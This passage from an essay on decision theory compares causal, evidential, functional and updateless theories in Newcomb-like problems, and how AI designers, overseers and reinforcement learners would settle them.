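The method also applies regardless of why something varies with the agent's policy. In the smoking lesion case, if the agent regards her own smoking as evidence that she has the lesion, the same mathematics would seem to require her to have some credence that she is the lesion. Causal decision theorists adopted their theory partly because it doesn't recommend giving up smoking for that kind of reason. To keep this advantage, they would have to restrict the method to things that compute or imitate the agent's choice, and it would then no longer cover every accurate predictor.

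The method also doesn't always bring the agent into line with a *causal* designer. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy evidentially, treating the agent's policy as evidence about everything that varies with it. If a predictor reads the agent's genes at birth, the best policy is to take one box. But a causal designer who starts work after the birth, and has no doubts about who she is, wants an agent who takes both boxes. An agent with the credences that the method supplies takes one box, so she and her designer disagree again, with their usual positions reversed.

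## Theories that tell the agent to act as its designer would have wanted

Binding gives the agent an extra option, while the simulation argument makes it unsure who it is. A more direct way to end the conflict is to change the agent's decision theory so that the agent works out what its designer would have wanted and does that.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. She evaluates comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem she might face, and gives each one a "cohesive expected utility":

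$$CoEU(s) = \sum_{w} ic(w : s)\, iu(w)$$

Here *s* is a strategy, *ic* is the agent's initial credence function and *iu* is her initial utility function. The term *ic(w : s)* can be read causally or evidentially, like the corresponding term in the formula for ordinary expected utility, so the theory has two versions. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to the problem she now faces.

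Suppose she is standing in front of two transparent boxes and can see the million. Ordinary EDT recommends taking both boxes. The evidential version of cohesive theory recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, because it ranks strategies as they looked before she knew anything about the boxes. An evidential designer who hasn't looked in the boxes ranks programs the same way.

The agent still uses what she has learned, because her current credences are part of the decision problem she looks up. If she learns that it is raining, she takes an umbrella, because the best strategy by her initial credences is to take one when it rains. Her evidence affects which of a strategy's instructions applies to her, but not how she ranks strategies.

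Under cohesive theory, the agent also doesn't need to have planned anything, because her choice depends only on what she *would* have bound herself to do. The philosopher Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", by contrast, sticks to a plan because she once resolved to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that a resolute chooser then takes both boxes, because she never had a chance to resolve otherwise.

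Meacham admits that the theory has odd consequences. It recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably drink if she goes. This advice suits an agent who carries out every instruction, but a designer who knew that she might not follow through would tell her to stay at home. In Satan's Apple, the theory permits Eve to stop after a hundred pieces but doesn't require it, because another strategy that is nearly as good as possible includes taking the next piece.

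### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein arrived at a similar theory by asking how an AI system should deal with extortion. In their Counterfactual Blackmail problem, the extortionist with the virus is a researcher who demands $100 million from a program to prevent $150 million of damage. The researcher can predict the program perfectly from its source code and deploys the virus only when sure of payment. The virus then stays dormant for a day, which gives the program time to pay.

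Suppose the program acts on what it observes. A message arrives saying that the virus has been released. Paying will cost $100 million and refusing will cost $150 million, so the program pays. The message arrived because the researcher foresaw that the program would pay.

Now suppose the program chooses a policy, and does so without taking the message into account:

| Policy if the message arrives | What the researcher does | What the program loses |
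|---|---|---|
| pay | deploys the virus | $100 million |
| refuse | keeps the virus back | nothing |

It chooses to refuse. If the message ever did arrive, the program would look up its policy and refuse, whatever that cost.

When the researcher can make mistakes, some programs that refuse will get the message and lose $150 million. Let *e* be the probability that the researcher deploys the virus against a program that would refuse, and suppose that programs that would pay always get the message. Refusing costs *e* × $150 million on average and paying costs $100 million, so refusing is the better policy when *e* is below two thirds.

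The margin is much smaller in a case from Yudkowsky and Soares. A blackmailer threatens to publish information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. If the blackmailer targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that she would pay at 0.011%, which must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

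Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing policies. She can choose to respond to each observation exactly as an agent who acted on it would, so she will depart from that policy only if another looks better. This is right if we measure results by what she could expect before observing anything. But among programs that have received the researcher's message, those that pay are $50 million better off.

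These theories are called "updateless" because the agent picks a policy before updating on what she observes. Soares and Fallenstein say that in a sense she acts as if she couldn't tell whether she was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction. Unlike the causal agent who thinks she may be a simulation, she can refuse even when she is certain that she is real.

### What FDT adds

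An agent that chooses among policies still needs a way to work out what each policy would bring about. If it counts only causal effects, it will still pay in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher has old code that the agent can no longer change. It will also defect against a copy of itself that already exists.

FDT changes this part of the calculation. Two systems that run the same procedure on the same input give the same output. So when an FDT agent imagines its procedure giving a different output, it imagines the difference everywhere that someone runs the procedure or accurately predicts it. In the formula for expected utility, *cr(w : a)* becomes the probability that *w* would be the case if the agent's procedure returned *a* on its present input. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent imagines returning different policies, but they think the difference matters only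 in problems with several agents.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the agent now compares only two outcomes, one where both players cooperate and get 2 each and one where both defect and get 1 each. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion neither runs nor predicts the agent's procedure, so her chance of cancer is the same whichever output she imagines, and she smokes.

| Problem | CDT | Policies judged by their causal effects | FDT |
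|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Retro Blackmail | pays | pays | refuses |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an existing copy | defects | defects | cooperates |

A critic might object that a procedure's output is a mathematical fact, which nobody can control. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same difficulty with physics. A deterministic agent that follows CDT can physically perform only one act, but it still imagines performing others and asks what would follow.

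It is hard to say when two systems are running the same procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The two calculators are doing different sums if the sign means the same thing abroad, but the same sums in different notation if it means the opposite. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines determines which description is correct, so nothing determines whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure. Soares and Fallenstein had already conceded that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of what would happen if an algorithm's output were different. A designer who works before the prediction is made doesn't need such an account, because she only needs to know whether different code would cause a different forecast, which she could test by experiment.

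Many predictors don't, on any interpretation, run the agent's procedure. Suppose Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend taking both boxes here, and he complains that one-boxing was supposed to be the reason for adopting FDT. A defender of FDT replied in the comments that two-boxing may be the right choice against such a crude predictor. A causal designer would agree, as she does about the predictor that uses age and education.

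### Judging theories by how their users do

Cohesive theory and FDT incorporate the transfer principle, so anyone who rejects that principle will want a reason to accept the theories. Greene offers one based on how scientists run experiments.

In Newcomb's problem, we can imagine an experiment that varies either people's acts or the decision theories they use. If we vary the act, we hold fixed everything it doesn't influence, including the predictor's forecast, and find that people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one. If we vary the theory, starting before the forecast, people whose theories recommend one box will mostly get the million, while those whose theories recommend two will mostly get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks that someone who cares only about causation can still favour one-boxing. In the smoking lesion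 case, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking.

Greene calls theories that pass the second kind of experiment "success-first". To make the comparison fair, we give everybody accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate. The rewards mustn't depend on which theory people use, just as we would learn nothing from a drug trial if somebody poisoned all the patients who took the drug.

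Greene argues for varying the theory rather than the act. Poor abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all stop people from getting what they want, but if people are equal in these respects, Greene finds it odd to say that the more rational among them will do worse. This reasoning explains the appeal of "why ain'cha rich?" better than the slogan does. But it doesn't refute CDT, because a causal decision theorist can say that varying the theory shows which theory to install in an agent, and that we have to vary the act to find out what the agent should do. Greene concedes that people who judge rationality by acts can consistently hold that rational agents end up worse off, but thinks they should stop blaming the predictor for rewarding irrationality, since it rewards anyone it expects to one-box.

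The two experiments also give different results for a variant of Death in Damascus. The man can pay $1 to let a coin that Death can't predict choose his city. Half of those who pay survive and nearly all the others die, so a theory that recommends paying does far better. But walking to Aleppo seems to have the same effects whether or not a coin sent him there, except that using the coin leaves him a dollar poorer.

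Greene's argument supports less of FDT than it first appears to. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect the forecast. Greene says that an experiment on this case would test an "agent generator" and would have no bearing on whether the resulting agents are rational. An FDT agent still takes one box if the forecast came from an accurate model of her decision procedure. A programmer would want to run the experiment Greene sets aside, because a programmer is an agent generator.

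### One-boxing within causal decision theory

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn defends one-boxing without giving up CDT. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 but came to think that two-boxers sounded self-pitying when they complained that irrationality was rewarded.

Spohn distinguishes an action from the decision that produces it, the state of mind in which the agent's beliefs and desires have settled what she will do. The usual diagrams of Newcomb's problem show only the action, which comes too late to influence the prediction. Spohn adds the decision and suggests that it causes both the action and the prediction. On this account, the agent is already committed to one-boxing, the predictor notices this, and she later carries out her decision. A decision to one-box then makes the million likely by ordinary causation, so CDT recommends that decision.

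A variation on the smoking case shows how Spohn's view differs from EDT. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking, he holds that a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. He treats the toxin puzzle in the same way. If you really decide before midnight to drink the toxin, which includes refusing to reconsider, your decision causes both the payment and the drinking, and it is worth making.

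For this to work in Newcomb's problem, the agent must have decided before the prediction, when she had probably never heard of the boxes. Spohn answers that people's minds can be made up about questions they have never asked themselves, such as whether there are polar bears in Africa. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. His answer doesn't cover someone who is still undecided when she reaches the boxes, because her decision comes too late to influence the predictor.

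The proposal is less strange for a program, since its code settles what it will do before it meets anyone. But the designer made that decision when she wrote the code, and everybody already agreed that *she* should choose one-boxing. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, makes a similar point about people. Someone who bound herself in advance is only carrying out her plan at the boxes, not making a decision. So a rational agent may end up taking one box, but in Schwarz's view nobody can rationally *decide* to take one when the boxes are in front of her.

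### A box with a bomb in it

FDT's defenders do think that an agent can rationally decide at the last moment to do what was best in advance. MacAskill devised the Bomb case to make this hard to believe. (Schmied's version, with the glitter, is an adaptation of it.)

In the original, taking the safe box (Right) costs you $100 instead of leaving you with a living room full of glitter. The long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the other box (Left) only if it predicted that you would take Right. It left a note saying that it had predicted Right. It was as reliable as the predictor in Schmied's version, and you are the last person in the universe, so no one will ever predict your behaviour again.

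FDT tells you to take Left. People who would take Left in this situation find a bomb there once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise keep their $100, while people who would take Right nearly always pay it. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you most. Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100.

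Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, said that FDT aims to maximise expected utility under the prior, meaning the probabilities before you saw any evidence. MacAskill replied that if you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus, you should still eat avocado by this standard. That reply fails, as a defender of FDT explained in the comments, because "eat whichever you turn out to prefer" is also a policy, and it has the highest expected utility under the prior.

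The defender then compared someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took an excellent bet, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. But the gambler has no choice left once the dice have fallen, while you can still pay $100 and live. The defender also argued that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do over that whole process. A designer has good reason to judge theories that way, but MacAskill asked about someone who is already in front of the bomb, for whom the rest of the process is over.

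Another commenter pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated you saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left for free. Your response to a bomb then had no influence on the prediction, and even an updateless theory recommends Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A selfish person would still take Right, since the simulation will end whatever it chooses, while a real person who chooses Left will burn. Updateless theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter saw this as a problem for advising people, but not for building an AI, which doesn't need to be selfish in this way.

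### Whose starting credences?

In Bomb, taking Left looks good only from a standpoint before you read the note, and any updateless theory has to specify that standpoint. Meacham considers three ways of doing so. The agent could use the first credences she ever had, but it seems arbitrary to give those more authority than her last ones. She could use the credences she ought to have with no evidence at all, which philosophers call "ur-priors". Or she could use the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. If she doesn't know what her initial credences were, a variant of the theory averages over the possibilities and also replaces her initial utilities with her current ones:

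$$CoEU_2(s) = \sum_{i} cr(ic_i) \sum_{w} ic_i(w : s)\, u(w)$$

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should follow her initial credences when she now knows more. He replied that this objection begs the question if it assumes that reasonable people maximise expected utility using their current credences. In his view, we are justified in accepting a version of cohesive theory to the extent that it gives the right verdicts. This position is consistent, but it means a verdict like the one in Bomb counts directly against the theory.

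Greene doubts that ur-priors give the causal version any definite verdict. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. One-boxing is the better strategy if that moment is still to come; otherwise two-boxing is. The agent therefore has to judge, without any evidence, how likely it is that the current time is before that moment. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual prizes, she should one-box only if that probability is above about one in a thousand.

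This makes her choices arbitrary. If she spreads her credence evenly over 10,000 possible days, she will one-box if the predictor acts on the hundredth day but two-box if it acts on the fifth, although users of one-boxing theories do equally well against both predictors. The evidential version of cohesive theory doesn't have this problem, but Greene rejects it because it advises against smoking in the lesion case. FDT doesn't depend on the date of the prediction either, but its updateless form still needs a starting credence function to weigh the observations the agent might make.

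If the agent is a program, the obvious credences to use are the ones its designer had when she wrote it. This gives a definite answer, but it makes the right choice depend on who wrote the program. Suppose two programs face transparent boxes with the same contents. Both designers accepted evidential decision theory, but only the second had looked into the boxes. The first designer's credences imply that her program should take one box, and the second's imply that hers should take both. It is normal for people who know different things to give different instructions, but it is stranger to say that what is rational for two agents in the same situation, with the same information, depends on what their designers knew.

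### Newcomb's Revenge

The view that an agent should have whatever disposition does best requires that some disposition does best. Schwarz argues that we can't identify it without knowing what situations the agent will face. In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, there are again two boxes, and the transparent one holds $1,000. A demon has worked out what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if she would take only one.

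Everybody should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because what the agent does there has no bearing on what the demon put in them. If predictors never make mistakes, the payoffs are:

| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent who meets each problem once gets $1,001,000 in total if she is a one-boxer and $1,002,000 if she is a two-boxer. One-boxing is the better disposition only if at least slightly more than half of her encounters are with the original predictor. Schwarz considers both cases equally far-fetched and sees no way to tell which she is more likely to face.

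One reader replied that versions of Newcomb's problem come up often in ordinary life. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, so she does better if she is trustworthy, and demons that reward those who would abuse trust are rare. This seems right about ordinary life, and it gives designers a good reason to build trustworthy agents. Schwarz answered that such cases may be less common than they look, because real people care about integrity, reputation and each other as well as money. The reader's argument also depends on how often each situation arises, so it can't show that one disposition is best in every situation.

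### Can we say which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated cases like Newcomb's Revenge, mentioning a mind reader who pays agents for being two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. They grant that no theory is safe from such people, and claim only that FDT succeeds in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour *in the dilemma at hand*. Newcomb's Revenge isn't fair in this sense because the money depends on what she would do in another dilemma. Schwarz doesn't see why that makes it less fair than Newcomb's problem, since the predictors in both cases pay people for a disposition to choose in a certain way.

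Greene's restriction is weaker, because it excludes only rewards that depend on which theory the agent uses. The demon's rewards in Newcomb's Revenge don't depend on that, so the case counts as a proper test under Greene's restriction, and one-boxing theories fail it. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every proper test.

Whether the stricter rule excludes Newcomb's Revenge depends on how we separate one dilemma from another. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a program that never sees the virus does well because of what it would have done if it had seen it. Yudkowsky and Soares have to treat seeing the virus and not seeing it as parts of a single dilemma, or their own blackmail cases would be unfair. But then we can combine Schwarz's two problems in the same way. Suppose a demon tosses a fair coin to decide whether to offer the agent Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, and fills the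 boxes according to what she would do if the coin gave her Newcomb's problem. The payoffs now depend only on her behaviour within a single dilemma. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem get $500,500 on average, while two-boxers get $501,000.

An FDT agent who knows about the coin doesn't lose here, because she will take both boxes whichever way it lands. This answers the objection but weakens the familiar claim that FDT recommends one-boxing. FDT recommends it only to an agent who gives low enough credence to having met a demon like Schwarz's, so its advice again depends on her starting credences.

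Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge another obstacle. Someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent is always punished, while followers of other theories may not be. They feel that this is unfair and that we should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a causal agent in a game built around a copy of the causal agent. However, they don't know of a principled way to turn every unfair problem into its counterpart for another theory.

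Demski's defence of FDT suggests a stricter framework, in which the problem is a tree of possible events. Chance decides some of the branches and a single player decides the others, and the player's reward depends only on the branch she reaches. In such a tree, a player cannot be punished for how she reasons, so fairness needs no separate definition. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* adds that updateless theory is optimal for these problems in the sense that its followers choose the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior.

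The tree doesn't favour any theory, but the measure of success does. Judged by the prior probabilities, taking Left in Bomb does very well. If we instead measure how well an agent does from each point she might actually reach, taking Left does very badly at the point where she can see the bomb. A defender of CDT can accept every tree and still insist on measuring success from the point where the agent is. We can therefore say which problems are fair without favouring FDT, but we can't show that FDT wins them unless we first agree to judge whole policies in advance.

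### Which designers would install FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT recommends itself in fair problems. An FDT agent who holds a blackmail letter has no wish to switch briefly to CDT, pay, and switch back, because she calculates that blackmailers would target her more often if her procedure allowed such switches. Cohesive theory also recommends itself, because it always ranks strategies by the agent's initial credences, so nothing she learns can alter the ranking.

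Other designers agree with FDT only in some cases. A causal designer accepts FDT if she works before anybody has gathered information about her or her program, but if a relevant prediction or copy already exists, she prefers to install the successor of CDT. An evidential designer will object to FDT once she has looked into the boxes. She may also want a program that doesn't smoke in the lesion case, if she regards the program she writes as evidence about the lesion.

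The commenter who praised updateless theory also argued that CDT and EDT would choose FDT over themselves in many problems, whereas FDT would choose itself. This is true if the choice comes early enough, and it counts in FDT's favour with a designer who is starting from nothing. But the causal designer endorses only FDT's behaviour in those problems, and the successor behaves the same way there.

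Bomb shows that designers who follow different decision theories can write programs that choose differently. Suppose that the predictor based its forecast on what the designer would write, and that she can see the bomb in Left before she starts work. Causal and evidential designers both write a program that takes Right and pays $100. A designer who follows FDT reasons that if her way of designing produced programs that take Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there. She therefore writes a program that takes Left, even though the bomb she can see will burn it.

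## Designers who set rewards instead of writing the rule

Instead of writing the rule by which an AI system chooses, many designers score its choices and let it learn how to get high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning. Whoever sets the scores can use a decision theory to do so, and the system can use the same theory or a different one to decide how to get the highest score.

### An overseer and an agent

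Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, models this with an agent that makes a single choice and an overseer who scores it. The agent wants only a high score. The overseer sees the act *a*, may also make an observation *o* of the world, and may have private information *e* about how to work out the score. She also knows everything that the agent knows. The designer cares about the utility *U* of the world's history *H*, so the overseer's score is an estimate of *U(H)*. If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), the score is

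$$r = E[U(H) \mid e, a, o]$$

and if she follows causal decision theory (CDT), it is

$$r = E[U(H) \mid e, do(a), o]$$

The expression *do(a)*, from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, means that we imagine someone setting the act to *a* from outside, so that the act is no evidence about its own causes. The agent can use either kind of expectation too. An evidential agent maximises *E[R | a]*, where *R* is the score, and a causal agent maximises *E[R | do(a)]*.

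Once the agent has acted, a causal overseer agrees that the evidential formula gives the most accurate estimate of how much utility the agent has achieved, but she denies that anyone should use that formula to choose. The agent will choose by whatever formula she uses to set rewards, so she must either misstate how well it did or encourage what she considers bad reasoning. Oesterheld suggests that she might prefer to misstate the agent's performance.

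Whose theory fixes the agent's behaviour depends on where the overseer gets her information. Oesterheld proves this for two extreme cases:

- *She relies on the world.* Once she has made her observation, the act makes no difference to her estimate. For all values of *e*, *a* and *o*, both *E[U(H) | e, a, o]* and *E[U(H) | e, do(a), o]* equal *E[U(H) | e, o]*. The agent then behaves as its own theory recommends.
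- *She relies on the act.* Once she knows the act, her observation makes no difference. *E[U(H) | e, a, o]* equals *E[U(H) | e, a]*, and *E[U(H) | e, do(a), o]* equals *E[U(H) | e, do(a)]*. The agent then behaves as the overseer's theory recommends.

When the designer bases the score on the world, her two formulas give the same result. The agent can't expect her extra information to move her estimate in any particular direction, so when it maximises its expected score, it also maximises expected utility by its own theory. When she bases the score on the act, the only connection between the act and the score is the act's effect on it. *E[R | a]* and *E[R | do(a)]* are therefore equal, and causal and evidential agents both choose the act she scores highest.

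### Paying for the choice or for the money

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time and the overseer never looks inside the boxes. If she scores each choice by the money she expects conditional on it, taking one box scores $990,000 and taking both scores $11,000. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) then takes one box, because its choice causes the score, although it doesn't cause the million to be there. If she scores by CDT's formula instead, taking both boxes always scores $1,000 more, and even an agent that follows evidential decision theory takes both.

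If she opens the boxes and pays out what the agent took, her theory no longer matters, since she can see the money. A causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can't affect what is in the opaque one. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box because it regards doing so as evidence of a high score.

| What the overseer scores | Her theory | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
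| the bare choice | EDT | one box | one box |
| the bare choice | CDT | two boxes | two boxes |
| the money she sees | either | two boxes | one box |

A designer who appoints the overseer has to choose a decision theory for the overseer to use, much as she would choose one for the system if she wrote its rule directly. If she follows CDT and the predictor in Newcomb's problem has yet to study her system, she wants the system to take one box. She can get that by appointing an overseer who scores bare choices by EDT's formula, even though she thinks nobody should choose by that formula. She would not want this overseer for every problem, because in the smoking lesion case evidential scores could discourage harmless smoking.

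Oesterheld's assumption that the overseer knows everything the agent knows also matters. Suppose both boxes are transparent to the agent but the overseer hasn't looked. If she treats the agent's choice as evidence of which program the predictor was dealing with, she gives the same scores as before. The agent therefore leaves behind the $1,000 it can see, even when the other box is empty, as an evidential designer who hadn't looked would have wanted. Updateless theories build this behaviour into the agent, but here the overseer's ignorance is enough to produce it.

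Oesterheld recommends that designers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail have her score the act before she observes anything new. The scores will be less accurate, which may slow learning. If she bases her scores on both the act and what she observes, the designers need to give her and the agent the same decision theory. Most real cases probably lie between his two extremes, and he has no result for those.

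*Abstract approval-direction*, an Arbital page, argues that one advantage of approval-directed systems is that their designers needn't commit to a particular formulation of decision theory. This is only partly true, because an overseer who scores acts by expected utility has to use some formula to calculate it. But she can change the formula when she finds a mistake, whereas a causal agent that has installed its successor would not want to correct how the successor treats predictions made before the switch.

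### What learners settle on

Oesterheld's agent already has beliefs about the world and a theory to apply to them, but most learning systems start with neither. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study "value-based" learners, which estimate the reward for each action and come to favour the actions with the highest estimates. The rewards can depend directly on the learner's policy, including its probability of choosing each action.

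Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers test it by randomly choosing each day whether it drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which to expect, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving looks well worth the extra time. But once such cars are common and people know they avoid risks, drivers cut them off. Careful driving then takes longer than it did in the test and loses some of its safety benefit.

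Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it selects has the highest expected reward for an agent following that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually favours the actions with the highest estimated reward and that its estimates become accurate. For its estimates to become accurate, the learner normally has to keep trying every action occasionally.

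In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the predictor knows the probability *p* that the learner will take one box. It puts 10 in the opaque box with probability *p*. Taking one box is then worth 10*p* and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. The average reward from the policy as a whole is

$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p$$

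which is highest when *p* is 1. A learner that nearly always takes one box gets about 10 each time. When it occasionally tries both, it gets about 15, so it raises its estimate for two-boxing and does it more often. The predictor responds, and if the learner settles down, it settles on 5. Nobody gave it a causal theory, but it learns to do what a causal agent would do. Any designer who was choosing a policy before the prediction would have wanted the 10.

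A learner can avoid this in some cases. If it stops exploring, it may settle on one box, because it no longer finds out that two boxes pay more. It may also face a predictor that forecasts each individual action. If those forecasts are 99% accurate and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, one-boxing pays far more on average with the usual prizes. This is an ordinary learning problem, and the learner should learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues think that predicting the policy is more realistic for AI systems, since a program can act more or less randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities. In an earlier experiment, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that standard learners maximised expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They concluded that the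 agent's decisions depend most on what designers reward and how.

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks better can't follow that policy, so it never settles on one. In simulations of a variant, Bell and colleagues found that learners that favour the better-looking city more gradually did reliably settle on the best policy, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

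A designer could remove the problem by scoring the choice itself, say 10 for one box and 5 for two, whatever the boxes hold. The reward for each choice would no longer depend on the policy, and a value-based learner would learn to take one box. But the designer would have to know which policy was best before setting the scores, and she may have been relying on the learner to find that out.

### Learning about policies, or about oneself

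*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) changes what the learner evaluates. Its agent compares whole policies and picks the one with the best worst-case expected reward. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held 1 and the opaque box held up to 10, and the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. At 55% accuracy, always taking one box instead of two raises the probability of getting the large prize by 0.1. That increase equals the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is also the threshold in Sjölander's model.

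The result shows less about learning than it may seem to. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn in this test and no uncertainty for its worst-case rule to apply to. An agent that maximised expected reward over policies, given the same information, would have made the same choice.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe a learner that predicts its own actions along with everything else, whereas a standard learner treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. What their learner does can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do. Agents may be similar because, for instance, they come from the same base model or have found the same solution to a task. Meulemans and colleagues show that such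 learners reason as EDT recommends and can cooperate with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

They prove that these learners come close to a state in which each does what is best given its own beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. The proof assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true description of the world, with the agent in it. This is a theory of idealised learners, so it doesn't establish what current systems do. But together with Bell and colleagues' results, it suggests that designers can give an agent something like a decision theory by choosing a training method, without having considered which decision theory the agent should follow.

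### Rationality as a relation

If an agent only runs the procedure its designers or training gave it, we might doubt that the agent itself is the right thing to call rational or irrational. In *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, Tash (1994) argued that rationality is a property of the relationship between an agent and a designer. His reason was that computation takes time. Someone playing speed chess against a program might know its full specification, and so have all the information she needs to maximise her chance of winning, but she still can't do the calculations before her clock runs out. It makes little sense to call her irrational for that, so Tash applies decision theory to the choice of agent instead. He treats the agent as an algorithm that runs at a certain speed and asks whether a designer could have chosen a better one within the same limits.

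Tash recognises that this only moves the burden to the designer. Finding the best speed-chess program can be as hard as finding the best strategy. Giving the agent a component that decides which calculations are worth doing doesn't help much either. In an example he takes from Ian Hacking, a gambler bets on which of two products is larger and has to decide whether to multiply the numbers or guess. Deciding how to make that decision can be harder than the multiplication. Someone has to leave things out, and Tash concludes that only a person looking from outside can judge whether they left out the right ones, so a limited designer needs another designer to judge her.

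On this view, a theory that recommends installing a rival is serving its only purpose, and the further question of whether the agent's act was rational does not arise. That would answer the objection to CDT, but CDT's defenders would have to give up their claim that taking both boxes is the rational act. Tash's argument also relies on limited computing power, and Newcomb's problem requires hardly any computation. An agent with unlimited time to calculate would still face the conflict between what its designer wanted and what CDT recommends at the boxes.

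### A causal agent for a limited task

Designers can have practical reasons besides limited computing power to install a procedure that their own theory rejects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects CDT, said in an online discussion that a causal agent could plausibly be good enough for the first very powerful AI system. He had in mind a system that carries out one limited task and thinks only about things fairly near in space, time and probability. It would not be superintelligent in every field or free to modify itself.

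These restrictions are meant to keep the agent away from problems where CDT does badly. Without them, a causal agent might meet a hard bargainer like the one in the Ultimatum Game, and both it and its successor would give in. Another participant thought this hardly mattered, because the first such system could prevent anyone from building a rival capable of exploiting it. Yudkowsky still wanted the designers to understand the better theory, so they would know which restrictions the causal agent needed. He compared them to programmers choosing between two methods of sorting a list. He would trust someone who chose the simpler method after understanding the more sophisticated one, but not someone who chose it because it was the best they could understand.

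A designer who follows functional decision theory (FDT) and takes this advice installs a rival theory's procedure, so in a loose sense FDT has recommended CDT, though only as a tool. She chooses CDT because it may be easier to build and check, and she confines it to a task where she expects its choices to be good enough by FDT's standard. If she learned that the agent would have to bargain with accurate predictors, she would no longer recommend CDT. Her choice doesn't refute FDT, because the difficulty of building a procedure is a drawback of using it that is separate from the value of the options it selects.

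A causal decision theorist may say that she does the same when she installs a one-boxer, and that if FDT's defenders can use CDT as a tool, she can use one-boxing as one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that recommending a rival procedure refutes a theory. But the FDT designer hopes her causal agent will never meet a problem where the theories disagree, whereas the causal designer builds a one-boxer because it will meet one, and she wants it to make the choice she regards as irrational.
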